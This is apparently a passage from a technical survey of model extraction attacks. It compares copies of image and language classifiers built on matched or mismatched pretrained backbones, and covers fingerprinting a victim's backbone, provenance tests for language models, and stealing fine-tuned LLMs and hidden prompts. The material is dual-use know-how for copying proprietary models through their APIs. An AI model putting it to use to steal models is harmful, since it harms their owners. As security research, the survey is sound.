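Atli and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker had a pretrained backbone but the victim did not. They trained a five-layer traffic-sign classifier and a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier from random weights, then attacked them with the same ImageNet photographs as before. To see whether the attacker's architecture mattered, they made copies from both a pretrained ResNet-34 and a pretrained VGG16, an older convolutional network.

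| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, no pretraining | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, no pretraining | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The ResNet-34 copy recovered 0.97 of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs when the victim had a pretrained backbone and 0.59 when it did not. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.73.

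Losing the shared backbone is only one possible reason. A network trained only on traffic signs has no useful features for a photograph of a dog, so its outputs on ImageNet queries may be nearly arbitrary. A victim that started from ImageNet weights still has useful features for the dog, and its outputs reveal how it maps those features to traffic signs. The victims trained from scratch also had fewer layers, a different optimiser and lower accuracy.

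The VGG16 results help separate these effects. VGG16 did quite well against the ResNet-34 victims, so most of the attack's success did not depend on using the victim's network. But ResNet-34 beat VGG16 by 4.7 and 5.3 points against those victims and lost to it by 1.7 and 3.3 points against the others. If ResNet-34 were simply the better backbone, it should have won in both cases. Subtracting one difference from the other suggests that matching the victim's backbone added roughly 6 to 9 points of accuracy. That estimate is based on four pairs of copies, and it combines the effect of sharing pretrained weights with that of sharing an architecture.

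### Swapping one language model for another

For text, the most informative swaps are between BERT-base and BERT-large. Both were pretrained on the same text in the same way, but they differ in size and have separate weights. Krishna and colleagues tried all four combinations of victim and attacker backbone with Wikipedia queries.

| Victim | Copy | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 F1 |
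| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 F1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 F1 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 F1 |

Copies built on the same model as the victim beat mismatched copies by an average of 2.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD. Using BERT-large instead of BERT-base for the copy raised scores by about 3 points on each task. BERT-large is therefore the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's size, since even if the victim is BERT-base, the copy will be slightly better than one built on BERT-base.

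It is unclear whether the benefit of matching the victim's backbone comes from sharing its pretrained weights. It may be easier to train a small network to imitate another small network than to imitate a large one. That would explain why the worst result comes from a BERT-base copy of a BERT-large victim, although BERT-large normally makes the more accurate classifier.

XLNet differs from BERT in both architecture and pretraining, but it was the better attacker against a BERT-large victim. On SQuAD with Wikipedia queries, the XLNet copy scored 89.2 F1 and the BERT copy 86.1, a lead of 3.1 points. With random-word queries, the lead was 1.8 points. XLNet is also better when both models are trained on the real SQuAD data, by 92.8 to 90.6, or 2.2 points. Its lead did not clearly shrink when both models learned from the victim's answers instead, which suggests that sharing the victim's pretrained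 weights did not help the BERT copy much.

These scores measure accuracy, not agreement with the victim. For an attacker who wants a rival product, they are good evidence that a stronger backbone makes up for not matching the victim's.

### StolenLoRA and the largest losses

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide much stronger evidence that the attacker needs the victim's own backbone. The victims were vision transformers fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA on five image tasks. The attacker used 10,000 queries to train another rank-4 LoRA, either on the victim's backbone or on a different public one.

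The paper compares existing attacks with a new one called StolenLoRA, which needs the names of the victim's classes. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, such as descriptions of a bird species in different poses and surroundings, and an image generator turns them into pictures. In the simpler version, the attacker picks from these pictures at random and sends them to the victim.

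In the selective version, the attacker first trains a copy on generated pictures without any queries, using the class names as labels. The attacker then generates more pictures, keeps the intended label whenever the copy confidently predicts it, and queries the target model for the rest. During training, the attacker gradually shifts the labels towards the copy's own predictions, which reduces the effect of wrong labels.

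The table compares the accuracy of copies made with the selective version and with Knockoff Nets, for which the attacker used photographs from a collection of 3 million captioned web images.

| Task | Victim | Knockoff Nets, same backbone | Knockoff Nets, different backbone | StolenLoRA, same backbone | StolenLoRA, different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 | 88.09% | 70.95% | 6.77% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
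| Caltech-256 | 94.47% | 85.69% | 41.34% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor-67 | 85.52% | 79.18% | 41.79% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food-101 | 91.07% | 82.53% | 14.47% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers-102 | 98.66% | 76.24% | 14.16% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

Every attack got much worse with the different backbone, but the size of the drop varied. On CUBS200, Knockoff Nets lost 64 points and the selective StolenLoRA lost 23. The simpler StolenLoRA, the best attack on that task with the same backbone, fell from 75.35% to 45.70%. The highest success rate, measured as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, was 96.60% with the same backbone, on Indoor-67, and 76.09% with a different one. The paper's abstract gives the 96.60% figure and implies that it holds across backbones.

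These losses combine the effect of a mismatch with that of a probably weaker backbone. Both backbones were ViT-Base models, but the victim's was trained to classify 14 million pictures into almost 22,000 classes. The attacker's substitute was trained on only 1.3 million pictures by masked autoencoding, in which a network fills in missing parts of pictures without using class labels. Its features were probably less suited to telling bird species apart, whichever backbone the victim had used. Wang and colleagues also trained both kinds of copy with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, which may have suited one backbone better than the other.

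Fine-tuning the substitute backbone on the real training data would be a useful check. If it reached only 60% on CUBS200, for example, its 50% in the attack would be a good result. Wang and colleagues did train such a model, but they report only how far its predictions differed from the victim's. The difference was larger on web images than on test images from the task, which they attribute to the different backbones. But Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD victims all started from the same BERT, and their answers also differed much more on nonsense than on real questions. Without a same-backbone model for comparison, the larger difference on web images is weak evidence about the effect of the backbone.

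Another missing comparison is an attack on a victim built on the substitute backbone. If matching the victim's backbone matters more, a copy built on the substitute should beat a copy built on the backbone with more pretraining. If backbone quality matters more, the better-trained backbone should produce the better copy of both victims.

### Same backbone or stronger backbone?

Raj and colleagues made a similar comparison. They ran their hard-label attack on victims with several different frozen backbones, copying each victim twice, once with ViT-L/16 and once with the victim's own backbone. They trained only the head of each copy. These are the results for Indoor-67.

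| Victim's backbone | Accuracy, ViT-L/16 copy | Accuracy, same-backbone copy | Agreement, ViT-L/16 copy | Agreement, same-backbone copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.9% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.7% | 31.3% | 39.6% | 45.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 22.1% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 29.9% | 26.0% | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 51.5% | 57.5% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.6% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 51.5% |

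For the ResNet victims, the better backbone depends on whether the attacker wants the copy to be accurate or to agree with the victim. ViT-L/16 gave a more accurate copy of all four, but the victim's own backbone gave a copy that agreed more with the victim for three of them. The clearest case is ResNet-34, where using ViT-L/16 instead of the victim's backbone raised the copy's accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered its agreement with the victim by 5.6. A copy with better features can correctly classify pictures that the victim gets wrong, which lowers agreement. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/16 copy of a ResNet-34 was right on 88.9% of pictures, compared with 82.0% for the victim, but agreed with the victim on only 77.9%.

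For the ViT victims, using the same backbone was better by both measures. The clearest case is the ViT-S/16 victim. ViT-S/16 has 22 million parameters and ViT-L/16 has 303 million, and both were pretrained on the same 14 million images. Attacking with the smaller network still gave 9.0 points more agreement on Indoor-67, 7.0 more on Caltech-256 and 2.3 more on CIFAR-10. Two runs of the attack with ViT-L/16 as both victim and attacker backbone differed by up to two points in agreement, so the gains on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256 are probably real. The algebra of frozen backbones also predicts these gains.

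A weak backbone can cancel this advantage. On Caltech-256, copies of the four ResNets agreed with their victims 7 to 21 points less when built on the victim's own backbone than on ViT-L/16. About 20 hard labels per class were probably too few to learn the right head on mediocre features.

The type of pretraining also matters when the backbones match. Raj and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-B/16 with the same architecture and size. On Indoor-67, all three victims had accuracies between 80% and 84%. Copies built on the victim's own backbone reached 51.5% agreement with the victim when the backbone was pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, 57.9% when it was pretrained on unlabelled ones with DINO, and 69.7% when it was CLIP, which was pretrained on 2 billion captioned pictures. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than the gain from matching backbones for any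 victim in the table.

### Are victims with stronger backbones easier to copy?

Raj and colleagues argue more broadly from their experiments that companies take a risk by building on foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data), because attackers can copy the resulting classifiers more faithfully. They say a foundation model already separates the classes of a new task, so the head adds little and an attacker with an equally good backbone can easily copy it.

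When the victims had frozen backbones, the results mostly fit the idea that a matching backbone helps. A ViT-L/16 copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.3% of CIFAR-10 images and with a ResNet-18 victim on 73.2%. The ViT-L/16 victim also had the most faithful copy on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256. But the ResNet victims were much less accurate, and the one built on ResNet-50 was right only 46% of the time on Indoor-67. A copy with good features tends towards the correct answer, so it will often disagree with a victim that is often wrong.

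Full fine-tuning makes the ResNets much better classifiers and removes most of this handicap. The table shows how often a ViT-L/16 copy agreed with each victim.

| Task | ResNet-50, frozen | ViT-B/16, frozen | ResNet-50, fully fine-tuned | ViT-B/16, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 44.8% | 54.7% | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Indoor-67 | 44.7% | 46.8% | 48.3% | 54.0% |

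After full fine-tuning, copies of ResNet-50 were more faithful than copies of ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. The victims' accuracy can't explain the reversal on Caltech-256, where ViT-B/16 scored 95.1% and ResNet-50 scored 86.0%. Raj and colleagues still see higher agreement for ViT victims overall, which is true of the smaller ViT-S/16. Its copies were the most faithful on all three tasks, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was tiny. The results therefore give a company that plans to fine-tune the whole network little reason to choose a ResNet over a vision transformer. With a frozen backbone, choosing a ResNet would reduce agreement mainly by making the product worse.

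The attacker's choice of backbone has a clearer effect. Against a frozen ViT-B/16 victim on Indoor-67, a ResNet-34 copy reached 25.4% agreement and a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.8%. Against smaller victims on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet-34 copy sometimes matched or beat the transformers. A weak backbone therefore puts the attacker at a disadvantage mostly when the victim has a strong one.

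### How the queries change the answer

In the *StolenLoRA* experiments, the benefit of sharing the victim's backbone depended heavily on the queries. On CUBS200, a copy built on the same backbone reached 71.0% when the queries were web photographs and 75.4% when they were randomly chosen generated bird pictures. A copy built on a different backbone reached 6.8% with the photographs and 45.7% with the bird pictures. Using relevant pictures added about 4 points with the same backbone and 39 with a different one.

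A likely explanation is that the victim's answers to irrelevant pictures depend on the features its backbone finds in them. A bird classifier shown a street still has to spread its probabilities over 200 species, based on whatever features it finds there. A copy with the same backbone has nearly the same features, so training it to reproduce these answers also makes it answer similarly for birds. A copy with different features can learn to reproduce the answers for streets in a way that doesn't carry over to birds. If the attacker sends pictures of birds instead, the copy learns directly how the victim classifies them, and any backbone that can tell birds apart is good enough.

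The results with hard labels loosely fit this explanation. Withholding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy from 75.4% to 67.0% on CUBS200 with the same backbone, but raised it from 51.8% to 56.7% on Caltech-256 with the different backbone. Exact probabilities may mostly help a copy whose features allow it to match them. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that hard labels kept the copy from fitting the generated pictures too closely.

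The queries can't be too irrelevant. When Atli and colleagues sent photographs of retinas to their other four victims, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy, even though victim and copy were both pretrained ResNet-34s. Retina photographs look much alike, so their features probably vary too little to reveal how the victim classifies birds or traffic signs.

Random words worked for XLNet even though the victim's backbone was BERT. Three advantages that the bird attack lacked may explain this. The attacker's rules gave the random-word questions the form of real SQuAD questions, XLNet was a stronger model than BERT, and the attacker sent almost nine times as many queries as the bird attacker.

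Architecture may also account for part of what looks like a benefit of shared weights. Zhang and colleagues trained three small networks of different designs on pictures of clothing and copied each with all three designs, using white noise as queries. None of the networks was pretrained. For every victim, the copy with the same design did best, reaching 40.9%, 62.6% and 23.7% accuracy, compared with 28.1%, 25.1% and 15.8% for the better of the other two copies. Two networks of the same design seem to handle noise in similar ways even when they share no weights, so an experiment that changes both design and weights can't isolate the effect of the weights.

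### An experiment that would settle it

A clean test needs backbones with the same architecture, training data and objective that differ only in their random seed. Such backbones would be equally good on average, so any advantage of the victim's own backbone would have to come from sharing its exact weights. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 suitable models, all BERT-base, pretrained with only the starting weights and the order of the training text changed. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, but the models are public, so the test needs computing power only for fine-tuning.

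Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned these models on standard tasks and measured how often pairs of them agreed. The two models in a pair always had different fine-tuning seeds, but only some pairs shared a pretrained model. HANS is a test for models trained on MNLI. Its sentence pairs are designed to mislead a model that relies on word overlap, and in its hard half the second sentence does not follow from the first.

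| Test | Same pretrained model | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| QQP | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, hard half | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Sharing the exact weights therefore makes two models more alike even when neither learns from the other. It raises agreement by one to four points on ordinary test sentences and by more than six on the hard half of HANS. On both SST-2 and MNLI, it removes about a third of the disagreements. However, these models learned from the correct labels, while an attacker's copy learns from the victim's answers to other inputs. Shared weights might matter more for the copy, because models with different seeds disagree more on unusual inputs. They might also matter less, because learning from the victim's answers already makes the copy more like the victim.

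An extraction experiment with these models could work as follows.

1. Choose five of the pretrained models and fine-tune a victim from each, for example on MNLI.
2. Send every victim the same queries and record the answers.
3. For each victim, train five copies on its answers, one from each of the five pretrained models. This gives 5 matched pairs and 20 mismatched ones.
4. Compare accuracy and agreement on ordinary test sentences, on HANS and on new queries of the kind the attacker sent.

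As the table shows, the matched copies should agree with their victims somewhat more often even if extraction adds nothing. To measure what extraction adds, the researchers would also need to train models from each seed on the correct labels and subtract this background difference. They would need several seeds because individual pretrained models can be quite unusual. Accuracy on the hard half of HANS varied by almost 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues also supply a statistical method for this kind of comparison. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test examples.

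The experiment should cover frozen and fully fine-tuned victims, with realistic, Wikipedia and random-word queries. If the victim's backbone is frozen and the attacker sees soft labels, a copy with the same backbone should reach 100% agreement, and a copy with a different one should fall short however many queries the attacker sends. With full fine-tuning, existing results suggest that using the same backbone makes a small difference for realistic queries and perhaps a larger one for random words. Including a stronger backbone such as XLNet would show how much better a different backbone must be to make up for the mismatch.

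Nobody appears to have published an extraction experiment that changes only the pretraining seed. The closest is Jagielski and colleagues' test with small clothing classifiers, but the shared starting weights there were random rather than pretrained. The answer matters to companies that hope to protect a model by hiding its origin. If a backbone pretrained with another seed works just as well, hiding the exact backbone gives little protection, because the attacker only needs one of similar quality. If it works clearly worse, it is worth using some of the attacker's queries to find out which backbone the victim uses.

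## Finding out which backbone a victim uses

Companies often don't say which public backbone they started from, but an attacker can frequently find out. If the backbone is frozen, the attacker can identify it with a few hundred queries, even when the API returns only hard labels. Fine-tuning the backbone makes this harder, but recent tests can still trace most fine-tuned language models to the public model they started from, at least when nobody is trying to hide the origin.

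### The list of candidates

Most identification methods pick from a list of candidates, so the right backbone has to be on it. For language models, the list can be fairly short. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected popular models with up to 3 billion parameters from Hugging Face for *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. Their collection has 377 derived models and the 78 pretrained models they came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses a similar collection of models with under a billion parameters, with 383 derived models and 57 pretrained ones. An attacker can run that many pretrained candidates locally. The true list is probably somewhat longer, because both groups looked only at popular models and Qiu and colleagues dropped any without a documented parent.

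The list also goes out of date. In 2023, Al Rafi and colleagues cited versions of BERT-base with more than 10 million downloads and versions of GPT-2 with more than 20 million. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026.

Evidence on which models companies use behind their APIs comes mostly from individual products. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Some say so openly, such as Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco that built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*).

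Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not say at launch which model Composer 2 was built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that an outside developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's API traffic through a debugging program, which showed a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. The company had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

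So the attacker may need only a press release or a revealing file name. But the name of the base can be less useful when the victim has trained the model much further. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive says the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Compute is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, but this is clearly a much heavier adaptation than three passes over a set of film reviews.

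### Fingerprinting a frozen image backbone

An attacker who doesn't know which backbone the victim uses can test for it. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) construct pairs of images that look different but have nearly the same features under one candidate backbone. If the victim uses that backbone, its head receives nearly the same input for both images and should give the same answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the head.

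For example, suppose a picture has three pixels. Candidate backbone A turns them into the features (x₁ + x₂, x₃), and candidate B into (x₁, x₂ + x₃). The attacker takes the picture (5, 1, 2) and constructs a second picture, (1, 5, 2). Under A, both pictures have the features (6, 2), so every head on A gives them the same class. Under B, their features are (5, 3) and (1, 7), so a head that picks the class with the larger feature would put them in different classes.

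For a real backbone g₀ and an ordinary photograph x, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖g₀(x′) − g₀(x)‖,

with every pixel value between 0 and 255. Chen and colleagues started from a plain grey image and ran 30,000 steps of gradient descent on the pixels. This happens entirely on the attacker's own computer, and the same pairs work against any number of victims. The attacker sends the pairs for each candidate to the API, counts how often the two answers match, and picks the candidate with the highest share of matches. If no share reaches a threshold, the result is "no answer". The threshold was 0.75 for two classes and 0.3 for ten or more, because a classifier with few classes often gives matching answers by accident.

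The experiments used seven candidate backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet from different providers. For each backbone, Chen and colleagues trained victims on six tasks with three different heads per task, 126 victims in total. The backbones stayed frozen during training, and the victims returned only hard labels. The probing photographs came from a public collection unrelated to the victims' training data.

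| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Victims identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 |

The method told the two AlexNets apart, so it can distinguish networks of similar design that different organisations trained. That matters to an attacker who wants the victim's exact weights. The 700 queries it takes are only 7% of the 10,000 that the StolenLoRA attackers used to train a copy.

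The method was less reliable when none of the candidate backbones was correct. Chen and colleagues built 18 victims on GoogLeNet, which was not a candidate, and trained another 36 without any pretrained backbone. The method correctly gave no answer for 13 of the 18 and 31 of the 36. For the other ten, it named a backbone the victim didn't use.

Accidental matches cause most of the difficulty. The constructed images often look like noise, and a victim may put all such images in one class, whichever backbone it has. On a cats-and-dogs task, pairs built for VGG19 got matching answers from VGG16 victims 66% to 86% of the time. With 100 classes, the figure was at most 13%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a rule that ignores matches on the most common label and accepts a result only if at least seven other matches remain. When the attacker had only random noise to start from, the original method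 identified 82 of 126 victims with 100 pairs per candidate. The stricter version gave an answer for only 41, all of them correct.

The attacker also has to know where the frozen part ends. When the company had removed the last block of layers from the public network before adding its head, Chen and colleagues still identified all 126 victims by trying different cut-off points. With the last two blocks removed, they identified 83. Most image networks detect edges and textures in similar ways in their early layers, so those layers are less useful for telling backbones apart.

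### What fine-tuning does to the fingerprint

Each pair works because its two images have almost equal features under the public backbone. Fine-tuning changes those features, so they may no longer match. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last one to five blocks of each backbone and found that identification generally became less accurate as more blocks changed. Five blocks make up the whole convolutional backbone of AlexNet and ResNet18, but less than half of DenseNet121's and MobileNetV2's.

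The decline was not steady, partly because the researchers used a learning rate of 0.001 when fine-tuning up to three blocks and 0.00001 for four or five. They suggest that the lower rate changed the weights less and so preserved more of the fingerprint. Gently fine-tuning a whole backbone may therefore hide it less well than aggressively fine-tuning the last few layers.

Fine-tuning blurred the fingerprints of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 much more than those of AlexNet and the VGGs. The first three contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages computed from the training data. Fine-tuning replaces the ImageNet averages with those of the company's pictures, which can shift the features considerably even if the other weights barely change.

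Deliberately changing a victim's features reduces identification accuracy more. Chen and colleagues retrained 21 CIFAR-10 victims, adding a term to the training objective that pushed their features away from those of the public backbones. Correct identifications fell from 21 to 7, compared with about 3 expected from guessing among seven candidates.

### Testing language models

A language model that writes text gives the tester much more to work with than a classifier does. Nikolić and colleagues use the simplest possible comparison. They send the victim and each candidate the same short, random openings of sentences and record only the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. If g is the victim and f a candidate, their similarity over T prompts is

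μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

which is the share of prompts that both continue with the same token. Prompts such as "To be or not to" are useless, because nearly every model continues them in the same way.

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so no fixed value of μ proves that one model comes from another. The tester also measures the victim's similarity to a set of control models, and names a candidate as the parent only if its similarity to the victim is significantly higher than any other model's after correcting for multiple tests.

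With 3,000 prompts, Nikolić and colleagues got a precision of 90% to 95% (the share of named parents that were correct) and a recall of 80% to 90% (the share of derived models whose parent they found). About 500 carefully chosen prompts worked as well as 3,000 random ones. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test picked up weak similarities between unrelated models trained on similar data. An attacker can skip the significance test and take the closest candidate, which was the true parent for 93% of the derived models in one collection and 89% in the other.

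A poor choice of control models can make the test unreliable. With four randomly chosen controls in the more varied collection, precision fell below 10%. A model for writing code will look suspiciously similar to any other code model if all the controls are general models.

Some models have several ancestors, for instance when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else had already fine-tuned, so Qiu and colleagues produce a shortlist. Their procedure checks whether the closest candidate is closer to the victim than chance would explain, moves it to the shortlist if so, and repeats until the remaining candidates look equally distant. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, the shortlist included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

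Both methods compare the models' wording, which a company can alter without changing the weights. The attacker's candidate is usually a raw pretrained model, while the victim answers through a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested four earlier methods in this situation, including the next-token comparison. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, none detected more than 2% of the related ones.

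Stemma relies on shared mistakes instead. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that the source model answers wrongly but confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. The tester then asks the suspect model each question with the four options in four different orders, for a total of 160 queries, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes as the source model.

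Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 87.8% of related pairs, and 91.8% when the source was a raw pretrained model. It detected 93.5% in a second test that varied the suspects' system prompts, sampling settings and access to retrieved documents. When both models received raw text without a template, the older next-token comparison ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than Stemma did, but Stemma detected more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

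None of these tests covers the trillion-parameter open models that companies have begun to build on. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the company isn't trying to evade detection, as do Zhang and colleagues. Tests that require a model to continue a sentence or choose among four options can't be used on a BERT classifier that returns only "positive" or "negative". Chen and colleagues expect that their paired inputs could work for text, but an attacker can't change words by tiny amounts, as gradient descent does with pixels, so constructing the pairs would require a different method.

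### Timing and hardware traces

A network's running time also depends on its design and software. Al Rafi and colleagues recorded when each kernel (a small program run on a graphics processor) started and finished while a model ran. They plotted these timings as pictures and trained a small image classifier to identify the pretrained model. It was right 90.78% of the time on traces from the 240 models in their weight comparison. They split the training and test data by picture rather than by model, and each model supplied several pictures on average, so accuracy may be lower for a victim the classifier has never seen.

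Fine-tuning hardly affects these traces, because it changes the values of the weights but not the sequence of calculations. But the traces reflect the publisher's software as much as the model. BERT-large models from different publishers produced quite different patterns, and TensorFlow versions ran up to eight times as many kernels as PyTorch versions. A company that serves a public model with its own optimised code would probably change the pattern. The attacker also needs physical access or something close to it, such as a probe near the machine or on the connection to its graphics processor, and a customer of a cloud API has neither.

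An ordinary customer can still measure how long each answer takes. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) use response times to narrow down the candidates. They then send images altered to cause mistakes and compare the victim's mistakes with those of known networks. In tests on 27 pretrained image networks, they identified the right one with 88.8% accuracy, using fewer than 20 queries. The attacker needs the probabilities of the top five classes, pictures like those in the victim's training data, and time to fine-tune ten example models for every candidate. The method is meant to recognise a design regardless of its weights, so it doesn't establish which of several public versions of ResNet-50 the company downloaded.

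### Uses for owners and auditors

The owner of an open model can run the same tests to find products that break its licence. An auditor who discovers a flaw in a public model can look for the systems that inherited it. Qiu and colleagues also propose their method as a defence for companies falsely accused of copying.

An owner needs more certainty to accuse someone of using its model than an attacker needs to pick a base, because a false accusation can damage a company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit, while an attacker who picks wrong loses some time. If an owner checks 10,000 products and 100 of them really come from its model, then at Stemma's overall rates the test flags, on average, 88 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its accusations are false. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using a score as the only basis for enforcement.

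Auditors also have trouble telling closely related backbones apart. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in public image backbones and tried to tell whether a victim had started from the altered version or the clean one. They were right for 19 of 27 victims built on altered backbones and 15 of 27 built on clean ones. The altered backbones were fine-tuned from the clean ones, so their features were very similar.

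### What a wrong guess costs

A copy built on the wrong backbone can be almost as good as a matched one or, as in the bird experiment with web photographs, nearly useless. Chen and colleagues copied four CIFAR-10 classifiers using pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection. Once the attacker had sent at least 10,000 queries, the copy with the victim's backbone was consistently the best by both accuracy and agreement, even if its head had a different design.

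Getting the input size wrong can reduce a copy's accuracy more than getting the network wrong. An API shrinks or enlarges each picture to the size its model expects, so the victim's answer may describe a blurrier image than the one the copy learns from. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) varied the size while using a ResNet-50 for both victim and copy. The matching size gave the best copy in 44 of 48 comparisons. For an indoor-scene classifier that worked on pictures 32 pixels wide, a copy of the same size recovered 88% of the victim's accuracy after 60,000 queries. A copy that used 224-pixel pictures recovered only 16%, or 43% if the test pictures were first shrunk to the victim's size. Changing the network's design usually mattered less, and a more complex design than the victim's often helped.

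An attacker can usually use extract-and-test to correct a wrong guess about the backbone without sending more queries. The attacker trains one copy from each likely candidate and keeps the one that best predicts the victim's answers held back from training. The right backbone should stand out if it makes a large difference, and if several candidates do equally well, finding the exact one probably matters little for the copy.

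## Language models fine-tuned from open weights

Attacks on models that generate text work in much the same way as attacks on classifiers. The attacker downloads the open-weight model that the company started from, sends prompts to the company's API and fine-tunes the download on the answers. How much the shared base helps is less clear than for classifiers, because few published attacks on text-generating models start the copy from the same weights as the victim. The closest experiments suggest that any good base usually works, at least when the prompts are realistic.

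### What changes when the answer is text

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Most attackers see only the tokens it drew. They train the copy to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p̂(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the victim's answer. An answer of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 hard labels, whereas a classifier gives one per query. Many of those labels teach the copy little, because the base model would have predicted the same token anyway.

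Sampling adds noise. If the victim begins its answer to some question with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, an attacker who asks once has a 30% chance of recording the less likely answer. Asking repeatedly reveals the split but uses up the query budget.

If the API also returns token scores, the attacker can compare them with those of the public base. *Diff Mining* subtracts one from the other:

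Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for token v) − (base model's logit for token v).

*Diff Mining* (2026) computes these differences over many texts and ranks the tokens by how strongly fine-tuning promoted them. If "plaintiff" and "tort" rank highest, the company probably trained its model on legal documents. The method needs scores for many tokens, but APIs that return scores at all often return only the top few.

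A language model also has no private head like the classifier's, because its output layer is included in the downloaded weights. The attacker and the company therefore start with the same weights in every layer, as the theorem behind subliminal learning requires.

The theorem also assumes that the company's model has stayed close to its base model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the weights of models before and after further training, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version. For specialist models trained on far more data, it was only 0.20 to 0.60, so an attacker who starts from the base of such a specialist must still recover a large change in the weights.

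Some companies do no training and build their product from a public model and a long hidden prompt. An attacker who recovers the prompt can run the same product without training a copy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats prompt theft as a separate kind of extraction, alongside copying a model's abilities and recovering its training data.

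### Measuring a copy that writes

Agreement between a copy and its victim is harder to define for language models than for classifiers, because two good answers to the same question may share few words. Researchers usually measure the copy's accuracy on benchmarks and, separately, how closely its wording resembles the victim's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

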